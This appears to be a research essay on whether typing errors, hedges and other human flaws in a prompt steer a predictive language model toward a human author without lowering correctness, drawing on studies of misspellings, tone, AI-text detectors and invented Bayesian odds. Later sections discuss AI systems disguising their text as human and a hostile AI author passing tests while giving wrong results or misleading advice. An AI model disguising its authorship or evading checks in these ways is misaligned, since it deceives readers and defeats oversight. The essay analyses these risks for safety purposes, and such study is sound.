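*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) cites research in which readers understood misspelt text with little effort and sometimes did not notice the errors. An experimenter who chooses errors that seem harmless to a person may therefore underestimate how much they affect a model. But even the lowest error rate in the MulTypo tests is about 13 times the rate of spelling mistakes that Kleinberg and colleagues found in human relationship advice, so an ordinary person's typos should reduce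 correctness much less than the typos in those tests.

### Tone and typing in messages from patients

Typing errors often come with other signs of an informal or anxious writer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested several of these separately by changing patients' messages in nine ways meant to preserve the medical facts. The messages were questions about cancer treatment and health questions from Reddit. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered them.

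The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home. Models can give different advice when asked the same thing twice, so the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation. These are some of the remaining effects, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Newly and wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
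| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Tone changed the advice more than typing errors did. Colourful language contains no broken words, so difficulty in reading can't explain all of these effects. But a small Llama model rewrote the messages in the new tones and may have slightly altered their content. A doctor might also treat a patient's tone as a sign of how serious the problem is.

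*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) addresses that possibility by comparing models with clinicians. When the patient's gender or the style of a case changed but the clinical content did not, models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did. Even if some response to tone is reasonable, the models seem to have responded too much.

Although the models' advice on these messages changed, Gourabathina and colleagues found no overall change in its accuracy. However, the models stopped recommending care to some patients who needed it. Accuracy did fall in a separate test of diagnosis, which used 1,333 case descriptions, most of them from medical licensing questions. When the models read the whole description at once, typing errors lowered accuracy by about 7 points, but swapping the patient's gender and changing everything to lower case each lowered it by 7.7.

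Swapping genders in exam questions lowered the models' accuracy as much as adding typing errors did. The swap should not have changed the correct answers, because the researchers had excluded conditions specific to one sex. Changing "he" to "she" also leaves every word intact, so it neither makes the text harder to read nor suggests a less competent author. The models may have seen some of the questions during training, so that any change to the familiar wording made the answer harder to retrieve. Because such different changes lowered accuracy by similar amounts, the loss from typing errors may not come from the errors alone.

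A model could correctly infer that a patient writes carelessly and still predict a reply from an excellent doctor, since the patient isn't the one writing the reply. However, what the model infers about the patient may affect the reply in other ways. Gourabathina and colleagues removed references to gender and then asked the models to guess it. Changes in the advice differed between patients the models guessed were women and those they guessed were men. A reply can therefore get worse because of what the model infers about its reader, even if the model's estimate of the author's competence stays the same.

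### Certain and uncertain openings to an answer

Hedges provide a cleaner test because they use ordinary words and can be part of the answer itself. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) asked models trivia questions and had them complete answers that began with one of 50 openings, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's".

The GPT-3 model Davinci answered correctly 47% of the time on average when the answer opened with an expression of uncertainty, and 40% when it opened with one of certainty. In one set of questions, 42% of answers were correct after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". With no opening, 63% were correct, so hedging usually didn't improve on the plain question. A few openings that named a source did better than the plain question, including "Online says it's", at 66%.

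The researchers found a likely reason in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites included in a common training collection. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the answer often phrase it as a polite suggestion. The expressions of certainty were about 2.7 times as common in questions as in answers, which makes them evidence that the writer is asking rather than answering.

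This looks like an inference about the author, but one more specific than general competence. The model may have treated confident wording as a sign that the writer needed help. Reading difficulty is a poor alternative explanation, because the openings contain no errors and the predictability of their wording was almost uncorrelated with accuracy.

Some openings may instead have made the model less likely to answer. When asked for capital cities, Davinci was right only 14% of the time after "We realize it's", but every time after many other openings. That phrase more often introduces something like "We realize it's late" than the name of a city. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between certain and uncertain openings largely to verbs like "realize", which presuppose that a statement is true. A phrase can lower accuracy because of what usually follows it, even if the model's estimate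 of the author stays the same.

The researchers also tried openings that stated confidence as a percentage, such as "I'm 90% sure it's". Accuracy was usually highest between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. In the training text they examined, people often wrote "100%" in phrases like "I'm not 100% sure", so the model may have associated "100%" with doubt.

### How base models and assistants should differ

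If a flaw lowers the model's estimate of the writer's competence, base models should lose the most accuracy, because they are trained only to predict how a text continues. Post-training rewards good answers even to careless questions. The chat format also marks which words came from the user, so the user's mistakes are weaker evidence about the assistant's skill. If the flaw only makes the text harder to read, both base and post-trained models should lose accuracy.

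The results for typing errors better fit the explanation based on reading difficulty. In many cases, the post-trained models that Zhao and colleagues tested lost at least as many points as their base versions. On school mathematics, the post-trained Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 at 40 errors per 100 words. But they started from higher scores than the base versions, so they had more points to lose.

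The results for hedging fit an inference from the text better. This is how accuracy varied with the opening in all six models that Zhou and colleagues tested:

| Model | Certain opening | Uncertain opening | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 9.1% | 7.9% | −1.2 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 31.3% | 33.3% | 2.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | 39.2% | 46.8% | 7.6 |
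| text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | 58.9% | 64.2% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 (post-trained) | 79.3% | 82.2% | 2.9 |

Among the base models, the difference grew with size, as the effect of buggy examples did in Codex. The difference was smaller in the two post-trained models than in Davinci. This comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-4 differs from Davinci in much more than its post-training, and a model that already gets most questions right has less room to improve. All six models are also at least three years old.

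Post-training alone does not remove the effect of earlier errors. The assistants in the running-total experiment followed their own mistakes unless they reasoned first. The important difference may therefore be whether a model continues from the existing text or works out each answer again. A base model used as a predictor continues from the existing text.

A direct test would give a base model three versions of a half-finished solution to a problem it can usually solve. The first would have typing errors in the question, and the second would have the same number of errors in the author's earlier lines. The third would follow the author's flawed lines with a clean restatement of everything the next step needs. If accuracy recovered after the restatement, the errors had probably made the text hard to read. If it stayed low, the model was more likely predicting an author who makes mistakes,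 and adding a skill vector like Karvonen's should restore some of the accuracy.

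## Which imperfections can be accepted without losing correctness

Someone who leaves human imperfections in a text hopes that a predictive model will continue it as a person would and still write something correct. This only works if four premises hold:

1. The imperfection makes the model give more probability to a human author.
2. That increase survives the evidence in the content, which may point to an AI system.
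3. The imperfection does not lower the model's competence estimate.
4. The model does not attribute the imperfection to an AI system posing as a human.

The premises concern flaws in the text that the model reads before it continues, such as a half-finished draft.

### Whether models use the cue

A flaw may distinguish human from AI text quite well without changing a model's estimate of who wrote it. For the chat corpus, Laubrock had AI models revise their messages after students pointed out what still sounded like AI. Removing these markers did not change the small models' judgments. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that adding human flaws would fail, because the small models' answers barely varied in any case and removing signs of AI is not the same as adding signs of a person.

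Training can also change how a model uses a cue. In one version of the training study, Laubrock labelled the more formal texts as AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. This pushed the model's answers towards the stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. Anyone who relies on typing errors would have to retest them after each round of fine-tuning.

However, both results concern answers to a question, while the proposal only requires a base model's continuation to depend on the errors. A base model should learn that dependence from older training text, so the premise is plausible for surface errors, but this is only a prediction.

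### When content outweighs errors

Even a strong cue can lose to stronger evidence. The numbers in this example are invented. A model reads a text whose content is 1,000 times as likely to come from an AI system as from a person. The text also contains surface errors that occur in 38% of human texts and 1% of AI texts, so they are 38 times as likely from a person. Before reading, the model considered both kinds of author equally likely. If the two cues are independent,

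odds of AI to human = 1,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 26 to 1

The errors have lowered the probability of an AI author only from 99.9% to 96%.

If the content is only 5 times as likely to come from an AI system, the same errors change the model's conclusion from AI to human. The odds become 38 ÷ 5, or 7.6 to 1 for a human, which is a probability of 88%. Without the errors, the model would have given an AI author a probability of 83%.

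The figure of 38 is generous because it assumes that everyone makes errors at the same rate, as did the earlier matching estimate for three errors in 300 words. Allowing for differences between people reduced that estimate to 14, which would leave the odds at 71 to 1 for AI in the first case and 2.8 to 1 for a human in the second. The odds also depend on the base rate. If AI wrote nineteen in twenty texts of this kind, they would be 2.5 to 1 for AI even with the weaker content evidence and the full ratio of 38.

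The content ratio is about 5 when AI systems always get a result right and a fifth of the relevant human authors would, and about 1,000 when only one such author in a thousand would. Errors can therefore be enough to make a human author more likely than an AI when a user asks for something people could plausibly have written, and Hubinger and colleagues already recommend keeping requests within that limit. Errors help much less with the ambitious requests that cause the worry about AI authors.

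88% is not very reassuring either, because an ideal predictor that sampled 100 continuations of the second text would write about 12 of them as the AI system.

### If the cues are not independent

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the people who could have written this content make errors as often as everyone else. They may not. A mathematician with an important proof probably checks it several times and shows it to colleagues, who catch the typing errors. The correct ratio for the second cue therefore depends on the first:

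probability of the errors in human texts with this content ÷ probability of the errors in AI texts with this content

The next table keeps the invented content ratios and changes only how common the errors are among authors of such content.

| Share of texts with such errors | Ratio for a human | Content 1,000 times likelier from AI | Content 5 times likelier from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 38%, AI 1% (independent cues) | 38 | 26 to 1 for AI | 7.6 to 1 for a human |
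| Human 4%, AI 1% (people proofread) | 4 | 250 to 1 for AI | 1.25 to 1 for AI |
| Human 4%, AI 0.1% (AI text is cleaner too) | 40 | 25 to 1 for AI | 8 to 1 for a human |

Proofreading is enough to undo the reversal in the last column. If the AI systems capable of such content also make fewer errors, the ratio recovers. Without knowing both rates, nobody can tell whether the simple multiplication overstates or understates the evidence.

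An informal writer may digress, mistype and offer opinions all at once, so adding up these imperfections can count one informal manner several times. One detection prompt in *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of AI-text detectors, asks a model to score "Opinions, errors, tangents, emotional register" together. This avoids the repeated counting, but the score doesn't measure how much evidence a tangent or an error provides by itself.

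### Human wording with AI content

Surface errors are evidence about who wrote the prose, but the safety concern is mainly about who produced the ideas. For example, a misaligned AI's plan is no safer after a person retypes it and misspells three words.

In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) had models reduce about a million web documents to outlines. Each outline item names the role of a passage, such as an evaluation, and briefly describes its content in different words. The researchers trained one detector, IdeaLens, to predict from the outline whether the document was human or AI, and a second, ProseLens, on the same documents and labels but with the full text. Most spelling and typing errors disappear when a model writes the outline, so IdeaLens can hardly use them.

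Their results on student essays come close to a test of what happens when surface errors are removed. After a language model had made minor corrections to essays by people, ProseLens labelled 45.8% of them AI, the commercial detector Pangram 4 labelled 54.6%, and IdeaLens labelled only 0.5%. Light correction had a large effect on judgments of the prose and almost none on judgments of the ideas. Part of the effect on prose may come from wording that the model introduced while correcting, so it can't all be attributed to the missing errors.

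The opposite case, human prose with AI ideas, is closer to the safety worry. Seventeen computer scientists, all graduate students or faculty, wrote 50 such stories, which Desai and colleagues later used. They worked from outlines of AI-generated stories without seeing the originals. ProseLens labelled none of the 50 stories AI, but IdeaLens labelled 68% of them AI based on their content, compared with 96% of the original AI stories. The rate may have been lower because the writers changed some of the ideas as well as the wording.

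For most of the history of writing, the person who chose the words usually had the ideas as well, so a base model trained on that history should treat human prose as evidence of human ideas. But this evidence is weakest for content that few people could produce. If AI supplied the ideas in one in ten human-worded texts of some kind, then even if we were certain a person wrote the words, there would still be a 10% chance that the ideas came from AI. Models can also confuse who wrote the words with who had the ideas. Desai and colleagues found that when one prompt asked about both, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on human prose with AI ideas rose by 14 points for prose and 13 for ideas.

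A more direct way to get content that looks human is to supply human content. Rajendhran and colleagues had models write documents from increasingly detailed plans taken from human texts. IdeaLens labelled 94.9% of the documents AI when the model was given only a topic, and 6.8% when it was given a full outline. The largest drop came when the plans began to include content as well as structure. Pangram 4 still labelled 92.4% of the full-outline documents AI, which was correct, since a model had written every sentence. This method doesn't suit someone who wants new ideas from the model, because the person has to supply them.

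IdeaLens also tends to rate ideas as more human when they include sources a reader could look up, or a discussion of downsides and open problems. It rates them as more AI-like when they include numbers without the context needed to check them, or claims that go beyond the evidence. Most of the habits that make content look human to this detector are good scholarship and don't make it less correct, though an AI system can learn them just as well.

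### Flaws that do not suggest a weak author

The objection that a flaw suggests a careless author has the best experimental support, from the chess and code models described earlier.

Acceptable flaws are ones that careful and careless people share. A reader can infer little about a mathematician's ability from "furioulsy" in a proof, but a great deal from a confusion of "necessary" with "sufficient". A favourite phrase or an old-fashioned spelling should have no connection with skill. The flaw also has to leave the text readable, so a slip in a connecting sentence is safer than one in a variable name.

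Another reply is that a model can reason before it answers. Reasoning removed the effect of earlier wrong answers in the running-total experiment, but those models had gone through reinforcement learning and may no longer be plain predictors of human authors, which works against the original purpose. Reasoning doesn't settle the question of authorship in a plain predictor either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that trusting such a model's chain of reasoning requires knowing what sort of reasoner it was predicting at every step.

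### Errors as a disguise

Hubinger and colleagues give an example of how background information changes a model's inferences. Given a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family. If the model has information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it needs another explanation, perhaps an earthquake. Background information also changes what a model can infer from typing errors. Haste is enough to explain them in a hurried email. But if the errors are in a proof that hardly anyone could have written, and the model has information that people ask chatbots for human-looking text, a better explanation is that a chatbot produced the errors to make the proof look human.

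Continuing the invented example with the stronger content, suppose that one AI text in twenty imitates human errors perfectly:

| Possible author | Probability before the errors | How many leave such errors | Probability after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.1% | 38% | 1% |
| AI system writing normally | 94.9% | 1% | 33% |
| AI system imitating human errors | 5.0% | 38% | 66% |

The errors make a human author about thirteen times as probable, but that probability was almost zero to begin with. Their main effect is to make a disguised AI the most likely author. The user has made the model predict an AI system that hides what it is instead of an ordinary one, which is arguably worse than leaving the text clean.

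The outcome is better when the content is only 5 times as likely to come from an AI as from a person. The probability that a person wrote the text then rises from 17% to 73%, and the probability that a disguised AI wrote it rises from 4% to 18%.

Most disguised AI text today probably comes from ordinary assistants used by people with mundane motives, such as students avoiding a detector. A model that has learned this may predict another ordinary assistant. That prediction is only as reliable as what the model has learned about who disguises AI text and why, which will change as AI systems change.

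Asking the model whether it detects a disguise may not reveal much. Laubrock found the same gap between internal states and answers with 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Probes separated genuine reviews from fakes with a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, while the models' answers scored between 0.00 and 0.86. After post-training, the models analyzed more closely classified long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail were nearly worthless as cues. They ignored first-person pronouns, the most useful single cue. People wrote the fake reviews and the models were small, so the result may not apply to AI disguises.

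### The six imperfections compared

The strengths below describe how well each imperfection indicates human authorship (cue validity), not how much a language model relies on it (cue use). "No experiment" means that none of the studies behind the table tested the question. Hedging has two rows because its two forms behave very differently.

| Imperfection | Direction of the evidence | Strength of the evidence | Cost in correctness |
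|---|---|---|---|
| Typing and other surface errors | Human | About 14 to 1 for three errors in 300 words, 3 to 1 if a quarter of AI texts imitate them | Probably small at ordinary rates; no experiment on errors in the author's own earlier lines |
| General hedging | AI | About 1.5 to 1 for a weak stance in opinion essays | Makes claims vaguer; hedged openings usually lowered accuracy compared with none |
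| Doubt about a specific step | Mixed for prose, human for ideas | No experiment | None if the doubt is justified; no experiment on later steps |
| Digressions | Probably human | Between 2 and 8 to 1 for asides in fiction; no experiment on technical text | No experiment |
| Uneven polish | A person wrote at least part | No experiment | Depends on what the rough part contains; no experiment |
| Idiosyncratic style | Human, if the model knows the writer | At least 7 to 1 for a correct identification in published reviews | Probably none; no experiment |
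| Reasoning mistakes | Depends on the mistake | From 10 to 1 for a human to 2 to 1 for AI in faulty programs | High: the text is wrong, and later steps often get worse |

Idiosyncratic style offers the best balance between strong evidence of human authorship and little harm to the text, but few users have a style that the model recognises. Someone who has published a lot can write the opening of a draft themselves and leave their stylistic habits unedited. Most other people would have to rely on surface errors, which do little harm but are easy for anyone to imitate.

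Justified doubt is worth including, however it affects the authorship estimate, because it helps readers see where to check. General hedging seems to be the second-worst imperfection to accept, after reasoning mistakes.

Digressions may harm correctness more than they seem to. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* found that inserted text badly disrupted a running count, so an aside halfway through a calculation could make a model lose its place. An aside between two finished steps should do less harm.

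The ratios in the table come from different kinds of text and different generations of AI systems, so multiplying them would be meaningless.

### Errors added after the model has finished

A user could also add typing errors to a clean answer after the model has finished writing it. This can't change which author the model predicted, because the model chose each token based on the text that existed at that moment. If it was predicting a misaligned AI, the user still has that AI's advice.

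Typing errors are evidence about a text's author only if the author made them. This is easy to overlook because later evidence often does justify a new belief about the past. Hubinger and colleagues give the example that finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow would strongly imply that it was already there yesterday. But someone who buries coins in the garden tonight and digs them up in the morning has learned nothing about what was there before.

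Added errors can still mislead a detector or a reader. They can also affect the next section if the user gives the edited text back to the model and asks it to continue, because the model then reads the errors too. They don't change the ideas in the earlier section or the evidence those ideas give about their author.

Asking for errors in advance is no better. A prompt that asks for a few typing errors to make the text look human is asking for a disguise, and people mostly make such requests to AI systems. A language model that conditions on the prompt should therefore predict an AI author.

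Selecting among finished drafts, by contrast, can work. Hubinger and colleagues count any method of drawing from part of the model's predictions as conditioning, not just prompting. Suppose an ideal predictor writes half its drafts as a person and half as an AI system and, as before, 38% of the person's drafts and 1% of the AI's contain errors. A user who keeps only drafts with unprompted errors will keep about one in five, and 97% of those will be the predicted person's. The method also selects for careless authors, and it fails if the AI author imitates errors. If the user also selects for exceptional content, the problem of the 26 to 1 odds returns.

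### Separating what must be right from what may stay rough

Many tasks contain a part that must be correct and that someone can check without knowing who wrote it. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, a second calculation can confirm a number, and tests can run a function on inputs with known answers. The surrounding explanation can contain slips and asides without making that part wrong.

A user wants a model to write a function that calculates the monthly payment on a loan. The user first writes the tests, including one for a loan with no interest, and opens the file with a comment such as "this is the version the branch acually uses, dont tidy it". The misspelt comment never runs, so it can't change a payment, but the model reads it before writing the function and may take it as a sign of a human programmer. If the function fails a test, the user discards it and samples another.

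With the check, extra computing time can make up for much of the loss in competence. In the earlier invented example with three typing errors, the next step was still correct 68% of the time. If a reliable check rejects every wrong attempt and each new attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one correct step in five attempts is 99.7%. Harder tasks would need more attempts, and repeated attempts don't help if the predicted author could never solve the problem.

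A function can pass every test and still return the wrong payment for an unusual loan length that the tests don't cover, and a hostile author could arrange this deliberately. A proof checker leaves fewer gaps because it accepts only valid steps, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

Nobody verifies the rough commentary, so that is where a misaligned author could most easily mislead the reader, for instance by recommending that the bank skip a test. Typing errors there may even make the advice seem more trustworthy. It is safest to use the commentary only to set up the prediction, keep the part that passes the check, and delete the rest.

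When work can be checked completely, the imperfections are almost unnecessary for judging whether it is correct. Independent checkers could accept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without settling how much of it Claude had written. But much alignment research, the running example in Hubinger and colleagues' plan, consists of arguments that no program can verify. The authorship estimate matters most for these arguments, and trying to judge correctness separately from authorship helps least.

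Of the studies above, the one by Rajendhran and colleagues comes closest to this separation. In their most detailed set of plans, a model received a complete outline and had to write it up without adding anything, so the outline fixed the content but left the wording free. However, they measured who seemed to have had the ideas and did not measure whether the results were correct.

An experiment could give a base model the same programming tasks with clean comments, comments with typos, and comments with asides. Hidden tests would measure whether the model's code is correct, and the paired-continuation test described earlier would measure how much its judgment of authorship shifts. Putting the same typos in variable names would show whether the code stays correct because the typos are confined to comments.
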